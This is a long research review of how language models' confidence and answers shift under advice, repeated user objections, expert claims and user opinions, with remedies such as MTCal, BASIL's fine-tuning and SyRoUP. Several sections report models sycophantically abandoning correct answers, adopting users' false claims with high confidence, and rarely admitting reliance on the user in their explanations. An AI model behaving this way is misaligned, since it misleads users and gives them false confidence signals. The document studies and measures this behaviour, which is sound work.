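These ratios match Gemma's averages because the example's two numbers were picked to produce them, and Kawada and Kellis did not run the latitude task. Still, the example shows how a model could apply the same rule to agreement and dissent but make large errors only on dissent. When the adviser disagrees, the discount and the overrating push in the same direction, and when it agrees, they largely cancel. Under this explanation, teaching a model to resist criticism would leave part of the problem unsolved, because the model would still give up too much of its starting confidence.

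### Results for other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, using 500 questions per condition. GPT-4o got 93% of the original latitude questions right, so they made its questions harder by moving the wrong option closer to the right one. The scores below measure over- or underconfidence in the first answer relative to Bayes' rule.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
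|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Visible | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.051 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Visible | +0.090 | +0.069 | +0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |

All three models gained confidence from seeing their own answer, and lost too much confidence when they received contrary advice while that answer was hidden from them. The ratio for Gemma 3 27B was 3.40 for contrary advice and 1.26 for agreeing advice. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 2.44 and 1.08, respectively.

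GPT-4o's ratio is harder to interpret because, with no advice and its first answer hidden, its confidence in that answer still fell by 15 points, and it changed its mind 35% of the time. Roughly half of its underconfidence after contrary advice was therefore present without advice. Such a general decline also raises the ratio for contrary advice and lowers the one for agreement, which creates part of the asymmetry. Gemma 3 12B had a nearly perfect baseline, so its results are the strongest evidence that the advice caused the excess.

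The last row is the most relevant to everyday use, because the model's earlier answer is visible in an ordinary chat. There the two Gemma models scored near zero on average, close to the benchmark, because the boost from their own answer offset their overreaction to the adviser. Kumaran and colleagues found that after subtracting the boost, Gemma 3 12B still moved twice as far as it should have. GPT-4o's reaction to dissent far outweighed the boost, and it switched 83.8% of the time even with its own answer visible.

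The researchers had no token probabilities for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, so they could only count changed answers. After contrary advice, it changed its answer 81.8% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 36.2% of the time when it was visible, a pattern similar to Gemma's. A small DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters didn't use the advice sensibly, changing its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after disagreement (33.7%).

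The pattern holds outside geography. The regression fitted to Gemma 3 12B's answers on SimpleQA has separate weights for a visible answer, contrary advice and agreeing advice. It also closely predicted the model's confidence on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

### From a fictitious adviser to a real one

The researchers invented the advising model and chose its answers to fit each condition, so advice that contradicted Gemma's first answer was right exactly when that answer was wrong. This happened in about a quarter of cases, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. The experiment can therefore show how a model responds to a stated accuracy, but not whether its final confidence would be well calibrated after advice from a system that really was 70% accurate.

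Real advisers also tend to make particular mistakes, and some mistakes are much more persuasive than others. Kawada and Kellis offered each model the wrong answer it most often gave by itself, as well as other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical error 65% of the time and the others only 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted theirs 99% of the time, but they also accepted about two thirds of the others. A peer trained on similar data could easily produce the errors that a model is least able to resist, and so mislead it more than the peer's overall accuracy would suggest. The latitude task can't measure this effect because it has only one wrong option.

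The adviser's label matters too. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models one answer from a human and the opposite answer from another language model. The models seldom changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards the human in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the questions, if the human was described as a domain expert, and in only 28% to 40% if the human was described as a friend. Neither source was more reliable than the other in the experiment. In Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose token probabilities Bajaj and Tiganj could examine, a wrong expert opposed by a correct language model still multiplied the odds of the expert's answer by about 20. Kumaran and colleagues measured the excess using an adviser introduced as a language model with a percentage attached, and a different introduction could change it considerably.

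Stated confidence also may not react the same way, since Kumaran found that stated and token-level confidence measure partly different things. The most similar experiment on stated confidence is in Dhayalkar's *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which tested eight small open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model saw a conversation in which it had apparently given a percentage for a claim, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. A user then reported another agent's percentage and asked for an updated one. Dhayalkar averaged the percentages the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities, and ran a control without the other agent.

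Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the updated confidence levels fell outside the range between the model's number and the peer's. Many of these updates followed a drift that also occurred without a peer. Counting only those that went against it leaves 4% to 38%. When the two numbers were at least 30 points apart, 5% to 24% of the updates moved away from the peer.

Dhayalkar's benchmark is averaging, which requires an update to land between the two numbers. Under Bayes' rule, however, two independent sources that each give 80% can justify a figure well above 80%, so some of the updates outside the range may be reasonable. They cannot be compared with a Bayesian figure because the prompts did not give the peer's accuracy. The finding that contrary advice gets excessive weight concerns token probabilities.

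## Persuasion over successive turns of a conversation

The adviser in the latitude experiment gave advice once, and the prompt stated how accurate it was. A user in a conversation can object several times, often without giving an argument, and the model has no record of the user's past accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured how such objections affect the calibration of both token-level and stated confidence.

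### Calibration error at each turn

In the experiment, three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) answered short-answer questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science) and Natural Questions (queries people typed into Google). After each answer, the model received a message drawn at random from a list of eight. The list included "Are you certain about that?", a claim that most people would disagree, and a remark that the answer was stupid. Only one of the eight messages contained an alternative answer. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

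ECE@T is the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) of the answers given at turn $T$. ECE@1 therefore measures calibration before any pushback, and ECE@2 after the first message.

The table compares four ordinary measures of confidence and a trained one, MTCal, which is described below. *Sequence likelihood* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its answer. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. *Self-consistency* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Each cell shows the percentage error at the first and second turns.

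| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 → 26.4 | 10.2 → 15.5 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 → 41.7 | 26.4 → 30.9 | 48.1 → 47.4 |
| P(True) | 22.9 → 32.5 | 25.7 → 27.4 | 44.4 → 43.6 |
| Self-consistency | 19.8 → 28.1 | 30.7 → 36.2 | 20.4 → 21.7 |
| MTCal | 5.0 → 2.3 | 8.3 → 9.2 | 4.7 → 2.5 |

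For Llama on TriviaQA, stated confidence started with a much larger error than sequence likelihood, but a single message added about 20 points to both. Averaged over all question sets and all methods except MTCal, the error rose by 10.1 points for Llama, 9.6 for Qwen and 2.9 for Gemma. Gemma's stated confidence on Natural Questions hardly changed, but its error was already 48% before any objection. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so a change of a point or two may be noise.

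Pooling the turns hides much of this, because overconfidence at one turn can offset underconfidence at another. When Zhang and colleagues put Llama's TriviaQA answers from every turn into the same bins, the error of sequence likelihood was only 9.4%.

The best response to most of these messages would have been to ignore them. They were sent at random, regardless of whether the answer was right, so an objection carried no information. By Bayes' rule, a model that was 70% confident should have stayed at 70%. The models had no way of knowing this, and outside an experiment people presumably object more often to wrong answers. The experiment therefore tests whether models stay calibrated when objections are uninformative, but it can't show how well they use justified ones.

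### Why the error rises

Part of the explanation is that the messages made Llama's answers worse: it changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of objecting from the effect of supplying an answer and found a pattern that would account for this. Objecting without offering an alternative led models to abandon right answers but to correct almost no wrong ones. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing with the model. Seven of the eight messages that Zhang and colleagues used supply no answer, so one would expect them to introduce errors and correct very few.

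Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because confidence could have fallen with it. Another comparison suggests that the conversation itself inflates sequence likelihood. Zhang and colleagues also computed the likelihood of the later answers as if each had directly followed the question, without the conversation in between. Measured this way, Llama's error was 7.6% at the first turn and 8.1% at the second, and it stayed below 10% through the fifth. Qwen's and Gemma's errors each rose by about one point from the first turn to the second. The second-turn answers were the same ones, with the same accuracy, but their likelihood matched that accuracy much better when the conversation was left out.

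This fits Kim and Kang's finding that the text before an answer strongly affects its token probabilities. Tran, who worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B, links sequence likelihood to how fluently the model repeats itself. An answer that already appears in the conversation is easy for the model to repeat, whether or not it is right.

The experiment has no neutral second message, so some of the change might come from the extra turn rather than the objection. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, includes such a control in guessing games where the model receives hints. In a game about cities, an exchange that only confirmed that a hint was valid raised Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) from 74% to 85%, slightly more than a real hint did. The model's stated confidence rose by only about two points. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift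 in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) also found little average change in stated confidence over five neutral turns in three newer models, but it used only 15 questions per model. An extra turn alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 20-point rise in the error of Llama's stated confidence, though it could matter more for P(True).

In an average of 23.7% of the Llama conversations where confidence, measured by sequence likelihood, rose after the message, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A rise in confidence therefore does not reliably indicate that the new answer is right. Calling it a warning sign would require showing that these switches are less common when confidence falls.

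### MTCal and ConfChat

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, MTCal, which gets confidence from a probe, a small two-layer network added without changing the language model. The probe takes as input the average of the language model's last hidden states, the activations from which the model predicts its next token.

Zhang and colleagues train the probe on a substitute for ECE@T, because gradients can't pass through the step that sorts answers into bins. At each turn, they sort the training answers into bins by sequence likelihood and calculate each bin's accuracy. They then train the probe to predict the accuracy $A$ of each answer's bin. If $c$ is the probe's output for that answer, training minimizes $(A - c)^2$, averaged first over the turns of each conversation and then over all conversations.

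Suppose answers with about 80% likelihood are right 80% of the time at the first turn but 50% of the time at the second. The probe learns to output 80% at the first turn and 50% at the second. If equal numbers of answers from both turns shared a bin, the target would be 65% for all of them, which is too low for the first turn and too high for the second. Zhang and colleagues trained a version with pooled bins, and its error for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 6.6% to 21.3%. With separate bins, the error was 5.0% at the first turn and 2.3% at the second.

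The improvement is smaller when measured by Brier score or compared with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the likelihood. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score over all turns went from 0.222 for sequence likelihood to 0.200 for MTCal. For Gemma on TriviaQA, MTCal's second-turn error was 9.2%, barely better than the 10.0% that Zhang and colleagues got from Platt scaling.

In one example, a model correctly names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model keeps its answer through two objections, then falls to 0.44 when it switches to Henry of Grosmont. This makes sense if answers that a model keeps despite objections are more often right, but a probe can also assign higher confidence to a wrong answer because the model repeats it. Tran trained a simpler probe only on Qwen 2.5 7B's first answers, then applied it to later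 turns. Its output rose on 79 of 80 questions for which the model repeated a wrong answer. MTCal is also trained on later turns, and its error for Llama stayed at about 6% or less through the fifth turn, so it seems to have largely avoided this problem.

ConfChat uses MTCal's confidence to choose the words of the answer. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens and scores each one as

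$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,c$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the token and $c$ is MTCal's confidence if the answer continues with it. From the second turn on, it also brings in the candidates from the first turn and adds the two scores of any token that appears in both sets. A token that was a strong candidate before the objection therefore has an advantage. ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3% and kept accuracy fairly stable as the objections continued. The same advantage could make the model slow to accept a correct answer from a user, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

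Both methods require access to the model's hidden states, so outsiders can't apply them to closed models. MTCal also needs conversations with answers marked right or wrong, and each of the main experiments used conversations from 800 questions. A probe trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on the other two question sets, but the training and test conversations drew from the same eight messages. ConfChat is slower than ordinary generation because it estimates confidence for five candidates at every step.

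Larger models may also respond differently. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, sent eight similar messages to nine reasoning models that had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-5.1 kept its answer throughout 545 of 578 conversations, while Claude 4.5 did so in 317 of 664. Token-level confidence averaged 93.5% and had an AUROC of 0.57, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues also wrote the confidence scores into the conversation, a method that had helped older models. It didn't help GPT-5.1, and random scores did slightly better than real ones.

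### Asking for confidence during an argument

Most of the messages in these experiments express displeasure or doubt without giving reasons. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested the effect of arguments on six models' answers to yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and implicit hate speech. The first persuasive message asserted the wrong answer. The next three argued for it with logic, claimed expertise or emotion, or just repeated it. GPT-4o wrote the arguments and was allowed to make up facts. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate exchange, which they left out of the conversation, and took the model's more probable answer as its belief.

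They then repeated the experiment while asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Research on people had suggested that this would strengthen resistance. Instead, a smaller share of initially right answers survived all four messages in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, averaged over six styles of persuasion. (For Qwen 2.5 72B, the paper gives two sets of figures that don't match, but both show a decline.)

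The effect varied widely. With the plain arguments, the share of hate-speech judgments that Qwen 2.5 7B kept fell from 61% to 5%. But for Mistral 7B on factual questions, the share rose from 9% to 45%, and Llama 3.2 3B also tended to become more resistant. GPT-4o-mini's share on factual questions hardly changed with the plain arguments (84% and 83%), but fell from 85% to 36% when the system prompt also gave it a "low-level confirmation bias".

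Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model for its confidence may expose hidden doubt, or that producing the score may make it harder for the model to keep its answer. Exposed doubt would not explain the large gains for Mistral. Whatever the cause, asking for confidence at every turn can change how often a model gives in, so results from such experiments may not apply to conversations in which nobody asks.

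Huang and colleagues also report that a model's confidence declined before it changed its belief. The table covers conversations in which the model changed its belief after the third message. The last column gives the confidence, after two messages, of models that never changed their answer. All scores are averages on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Model | Before persuasion | After message 1 | After message 2 | At the change | Never changed, after message 2 |
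|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.21 | 4.04 | 3.70 | 3.91 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.88 | 4.75 | 4.51 | 4.23 | 4.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.34 | 3.72 | 4.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.97 | 4.18 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42 | 4.56 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.74 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 4.82 | 3.60 |

Confidence fell steadily before a change of position in the first three models, but not in the other three. Even a steady fall isn't always a useful warning. After two messages, Mistral was as confident when it was about to change position as when it never did. GPT-4o-mini's scores were more informative, at 3.70 before a change and 4.50 when none followed. But 62% of all changes came right after the first message, before any trend could appear.

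### Why confidence both rises and falls

Zhang and colleagues found that confidence can rise as a model abandons a right answer, while Huang and colleagues found that it tends to decline beforehand. These findings are compatible because they concern confidence in different answers. Suppose a model's belief in its original answer to a yes-or-no question falls from 90% to 75%, 60%, 40% and 20% over four messages. It switches answers at the third message, so its confidence in its current answer goes from 90% to 75%, 60%, 60% and 80%. The decline before the switch is in confidence in the original answer, and the rise afterward is in confidence in the opposite one.

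In one conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*, GPT-4o-mini first said that elves are immortal, with a confidence of 5. After an argument that they are merely ageless, it said they aren't immortal, with a confidence of 4. After one more argument, it repeated this wrong answer with a confidence of 5, the same as it had given for the correct answer. The side exchange showed the change of belief only at that last message, one turn after the model's reply had switched.

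As the table shows, average confidence also rose for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B when they changed their answers, but it kept falling for Mistral and Qwen 2.5 72B. Confidence therefore doesn't always rebound when a model adopts a wrong answer, at least not immediately.

The results also depend on how confidence is measured. The 23.7% figure comes from sequence likelihood, whereas Huang and colleagues used stated scores. Tran measured both in the same conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B and found that stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while sequence likelihood often rose. One more user message lowered the calibration error of stated confidence and raised that of sequence likelihood. Zhang and colleagues had found that the calibration error of stated confidence rose for the same model, from 43.6% to 58.2% on TriviaQA. The two findings probably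 differ because of changes in accuracy. Calibration improves when an overconfident model lowers its stated confidence and stays as accurate, but it can get worse if the message also makes the model abandon many right answers.

Stated confidence can also barely change when answers do. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested recent models that answer questions about images, and found that repeating the same assertion three times could make a model abandon a correct answer. Average stated confidence changed by at most 7.9 points in any condition. Increases and decreases could cancel out in an average, but a user who saw only the confidence level would usually have had little sign that the answer had changed.

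## The same opinion from a user and from a third party

When a model's confidence changes after a user objects, the model may have treated the objection as evidence, or it may have deferred to the user because they are the user. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by attributing the same opinion either to the user or to someone else. They measured the confidence the models stated, as a percentage or a decimal.

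### Three versions of one question

For example, a model reads the start of a negotiation and estimates the probability of a deal. The new evidence is that both speakers are willing to compromise. In the neutral version, the prompt tells the model to suppose this. In the third-party version, a person with a common first name believes there will be a deal because both speakers are willing to compromise. The user version replaces the name with "I".

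The difference between the neutral and third-party versions is meant to show the effect of an opinion regardless of who holds it. The difference between the third-party and user versions shows the added effect of attributing the opinion to the user. Earlier tests usually compared a neutral prompt with one containing the user's opinion, so they counted both effects as sycophancy.

The second comparison is cleaner than the first because the third-party and user prompts differ only in who holds the view. The neutral prompt also differs from both in how it presents the evidence, which it states as fact rather than as somebody's reason. If a model treats that reason as unreliable, its confidence could be lower after a supportive opinion than before.

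Even the second comparison doesn't isolate deference perfectly. A model might assume that the user knows more about the situation than a stranger called Emma does, which would justify giving the user's opinion some extra weight. But Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who reports only one outside opinion may seem to share it, so the model's answers in the third-party version could already reflect some deference.

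### The two measures

The first measure is the extra shift in log odds. If $p_{\text{third}}$ and $p_{\text{user}}$ are the probabilities the model states in the two versions, then

$$\text{user shift} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{third}}}{1-p_{\text{third}}}$$

The second measure compares the stated probability with the one implied by the model's other statements. In separate prompts, the model gives the probability of the outcome $X$ before the evidence, and the probability of the evidence $E$ with and without that outcome. Bayes' rule combines these into a benchmark:

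$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

The Bayesian error is the root mean square difference between the stated probability and this benchmark over all questions. Atwell and colleagues then calculate how much the error changes between versions. The method doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for moral questions.

Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 50% before it gets the evidence, and estimates that both speakers would be willing to compromise in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and 30% of those that don't. The benchmark is then $0.30/(0.30+0.15)$, or 67%. Suppose also that the model's stated confidence is 70% in the neutral version, 75% in the third-party version and 85% in the user version. Its odds are then 3 to 1 when the opinion comes from a third party and about 5.7 to 1 when it comes from the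 user, a shift of 0.64 in log odds. Its error rises from 8 points to 18.

The benchmark stays at 67% in all three versions because it includes the evidence but not the opinion. If the user were a good forecaster, a figure above 67% would be correct, but this measure would count it as an error. The first measure is therefore better evidence of deference. The benchmark's accuracy also depends on the model's answers to the hypothetical questions, and 16.7% of the benchmarks were exactly 0% or 100%.

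### How much the user adds

Atwell and colleagues used three kinds of uncertain question: how a partly shown conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behavior was socially acceptable. A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the first two, and the country served as the evidence for the third. The opinion always favored the outcome that the evidence was meant to support, so the experiment doesn't test how models respond to contrary advice. The models in the latitude experiment overreacted to such advice.

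The table gives shifts in log odds. The fourth column converts the user shift into a percentage, assuming the model would state 50% after hearing the same opinion from a third party. The last column gives the change in Bayesian error from the neutral version to the user version.

| Model | Third party vs. neutral | User vs. third party | 50% becomes | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 76% | +5.9 points |
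| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 65% | +3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% | −3.2 points |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | 55% | +1.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 52% | +0.4 points |

The user's opinion had a significantly larger effect than a third party's in all six models, but in the two commercial models the difference was only about two percentage points. The user's opinion shifted GPT-4o mini's stated probability considerably, but a third party's opinion produced a shift about four fifths as large. Testing only the user's opinion would have made the whole shift look like sycophancy. In the two small Llama models, by contrast, only the user's opinion raised the stated probability.

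The size of the effect depends on how the researchers sample answers and how they word the opinion. When they drew five answers per question instead of taking the model's single most probable one, the user shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35. In a small check on Llama 3.2 3B, the shift was 0.62 with "I believe", 0.59 with "I think", and 0.86 with "I'm pretty sure" or similar wording.

### When deference offsets another error

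The models were inconsistent before they read any opinion. Their error in the neutral version ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral, so the changes in the last column are small by comparison.

Those averages also combine cases where the user shift increases the error with cases where it reduces it. Suppose the model in the example had stayed at 50% after the third party's opinion, despite the evidence. The same user shift of 0.64 would take it to 65%, and its error would fall from 17 points to about 1. Atwell and colleagues call this a compensatory distortion, because the model gets closer to the right number for a bad reason.

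They split the cases in which the user's opinion raised the stated probability by whether the neutral figure was already above the benchmark (updating too much) or below it (updating too little). Error rose by 3 to 21 points in the first group and fell by 9 to 36 points in the second. Error had to rise in the first group, because raising a number that is already too high moves it further from the benchmark, so only the size of the increase is informative. In the second group, error could have risen if the models had overshot the benchmark by enough, but on average they didn't.

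People who use a model's stated confidence can't rely on this offset, because it helps only when the user favors the outcome that the evidence supports. A user who favored the opposite outcome would presumably move a model that updates too little even further from the benchmark.

### Three remedies

The first remedy corrects the model's probabilities afterwards. Where correct answers exist, Atwell and colleagues use isotonic regression to fit a curve that maps the model's initial probabilities to observed frequencies. They then multiply the odds of the final probability by the same factor by which the correction changed the initial odds, and recalculate the benchmark. Correcting both probabilities significantly reduced Bayesian error, whereas correcting only the initial ones increased it.

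However, the correction can't remove deference, because it multiplies the odds in the third-party and user versions by the same factor, which cancels when the two are compared. For Llama 3.2 3B, the user shift was 0.62 before the correction and 0.61 after. The benchmark's odds change by that factor too. If the correction raised the initial 50% in the example to 80%, the benchmark would go from 67% to 89% and the user version from 85% to 96%. The gap would shrink from 18 points to 7, although the user version's odds would still be 2.8 times the benchmark's. Much of the lower error may therefore come from moving probabilities to a part of the scale where the same inconsistency looks smaller. The correction also cut the share of benchmarks at exactly 0% or 100% to 4.9%.

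The other two remedies retrain the model. BayesSFT uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given outputs. The researchers selected the 200 neutral answers per task closest to the benchmark and trained the model to give those numbers in all three versions. BayesDPO uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, here the one closer to the benchmark. The researchers tried both methods on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model.

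| Llama 3.2 1B | Third party vs. neutral | User vs. third party | User vs. neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | +1.16 | +1.16 |
| BayesSFT | +0.66 | +0.12 | +0.78 |
| BayesDPO | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.70 |

Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error in all three versions. But BayesSFT narrowed the difference between the user and the stranger largely by making the model follow the stranger. With five samples per question, it increased the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34, so BayesDPO is more convincing. Both methods share a drawback with the benchmark, because a model that learned to give the same number with or without an opinion would also ignore people who know something.

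### A user who says how sure they are

A user's confidence is one clue to how likely their opinion is to be correct. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) added a sentence to the user's suggestion saying that the user was about 20% or 80% sure of being correct.

The user's stated confidence made surprisingly little difference. When every suggestion was wrong, Qwen2 72B's accuracy at forecasting the outcomes of conversations fell by 20.2 points if the user was 80% sure and 17.4 points if the user was 20% sure. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 49.1 and 47.5 points, respectively. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a deal occurs, being 20% sure of one answer means thinking the other is 80% likely, so a model that interpreted the percentage literally would have used the wrong suggestions made with 20% confidence as evidence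 for the right answer.

To measure the effect on confidence, Sicilia and colleagues used Platt scaling to turn stated and token-level confidence into probabilities of being right. Brier scores for conversation forecasting improved after a suggestion. For stated confidence, they improved by 0.12 when users were always right and by 0.08 when users were always wrong, but by only about 0.02 when users were right 25% or 75% of the time. Sicilia and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty estimates are robust to suggestions.

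The scores could also improve without confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones any better, because the researchers refitted the scaling for each mix of users. If the users are always wrong and the model usually follows them, nearly all its answers are wrong, and a constant low confidence scores well. Always reporting the average accuracy gives a Brier score of 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and 0.09 when it is 10%.

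Their remedy, SyRoUP, gives each kind of suggestion its own version of the Platt curve:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = (\alpha + a_u)\,z + (\beta + b_u)$$

Here $z$ is the raw confidence, $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right, and $u$ indicates whether the user made no suggestion, made one without a percentage, or made one and was 20% or 80% sure. Ordinary Platt scaling leaves out $a_u$ and $b_u$, so it maps a raw score of 0.9 to the same probability whether the model answered alone or repeated an unsure user's suggestion.

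SyRoUP helped when the users were calibrated, meaning they were right 20% of the time when 20% sure and 80% of the time when 80% sure. On conversation forecasting, token-level confidence then explained 5.0% of the variance in correctness, compared with −0.6% under ordinary scaling (a negative figure means the predictions were worse than always reporting the average accuracy). For stated confidence, the variance explained rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, a gain not much larger than the spread between runs. When the users' percentages were meaningless, SyRoUP did slightly worse than ordinary scaling for stated confidence and barely better for token-level confidence. SyRoUP therefore needs past answers from users whose reliability resembles that of future users, and even then most errors remain unpredictable.

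People are unlikely to notice the user's influence by reading the model's reasoning. Only 1.5% of the explanations that Sicilia and colleagues examined mentioned relying on the user's suggestion.

### False claims from a self-declared expert

Newer models are much harder to mislead with a bare assertion. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a wrong answer asserted by a user who claimed expertise, such as an experienced physician confident that option B was correct. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model then gave the user's wrong answer. The last two columns show the average change in token-level confidence, which was not available for every model.

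| Model | Follow rate | Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | −51 points | +69 points |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | −17 points | +31 points |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 33% | −14 points | +17 points |
| GPT-4o | 16% | −5 points | +6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | −1 point | +2 points |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 8% | −3 points | +4 points |
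| GPT-5 | 4% | – | – |

In these models, answers and probabilities moved together. GPT-4 was also more confident in the wrong answers it took from the user (95%) than it had been in its own right answers (87%), so its confidence would not have helped identify the errors. The shifts aren't strictly comparable between models, because Çelebi and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities by a different amount. They rescaled Grok's much more strongly than GPT-4's, which makes Grok's shifts look smaller.

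Because the claims were always false, a model that ignored everyone would score nearly perfectly. PARROT can show that GPT-5 resists false claims, but not that it gives experts the right weight.

### Uncertainty as an alternative explanation

A model may also change its answer because it doesn't know the right one. By Bayes' rule, it should switch more readily when its own confidence is low, and that wouldn't be sycophancy. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* with a procedure they call MUSE.

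They first asked each model the same ten-option question 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of its answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of draws in which the model chose option $a$. Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. The researchers then gave the model four of the options, let it choose, and introduced a fifth, which was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to it, averaged over seven models.

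| Questions | All questions | Entropy 0 | Entropy above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Some models switched answers much more often when they were uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of the economics questions it had answered consistently and on 77% of those it had answered inconsistently. GPT-5.4's rates on the economics questions were 5.5% and 21.9%, but its rates on medical diagnosis were nearly equal (16.6% and 18.1%).

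Guo and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate sycophancy, which they define as switching at zero entropy, meaning on questions the model otherwise answers consistently. But on these figures, excluding the uncertain questions lowers the average switching rate by only two to three points, because models answered most questions consistently and often switched on those too.

It is doubtful whether the remainder is sycophancy either. In the main experiment, the prompt only asked the model to consider another option, without saying that anyone favored it, so there was no one to agree with. Some answers may have switched just because the model was asked to think again. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" alone changed 4% to 11% of answers, compared with 15% to 34% for an explicit false claim. Zero entropy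 also doesn't mean the model is right or should be certain, since a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times.

Guo and colleagues also varied who proposed the new option. Models generally switched more often when the user said "I believe" than when the wording was neutral, and more often still when the prompt attributed the option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Guo and colleagues describe this as deference to the user's expertise, but the experts in these prompts are third parties. In BASIL, the user had more influence than a stranger identified only by first name, while here outside experts usually had more influence than the user. Models evidently respond to credentials as well as to who is speaking to them. Bajaj and Tiganj found much the same when they compared a domain expert with a friend.

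*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tested eight models, also supports the uncertainty explanation. The models almost always held on to well-established facts, however the user applied pressure. On puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. The difficulty of checking the claim mattered far more than the user's tactics.

Uncertainty and deference could both contribute to the shifts. A model's uncertainty about a negotiation can explain why an opinion sways the model at all, but not why "I believe" sways it more than "Emma believes", since the question and the evidence are the same. Uncertainty could still amplify the difference between the two. Atwell and colleagues chose questions without clear answers, so the shifts they found in response to users' opinions might be smaller on questions that the model can answer on its own.

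### Does training for agreement harm calibration?

Many researchers trace sycophancy to training on human approval, which can reward agreement with the user. If such training changed a model's probabilities as well as its replies, it might damage calibration even when no user gives an opinion. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B. The training rewarded the model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, penalized it for contradicting them, and gave a bonus for confident language. Sahoo compared the trained model with the original and with a copy fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

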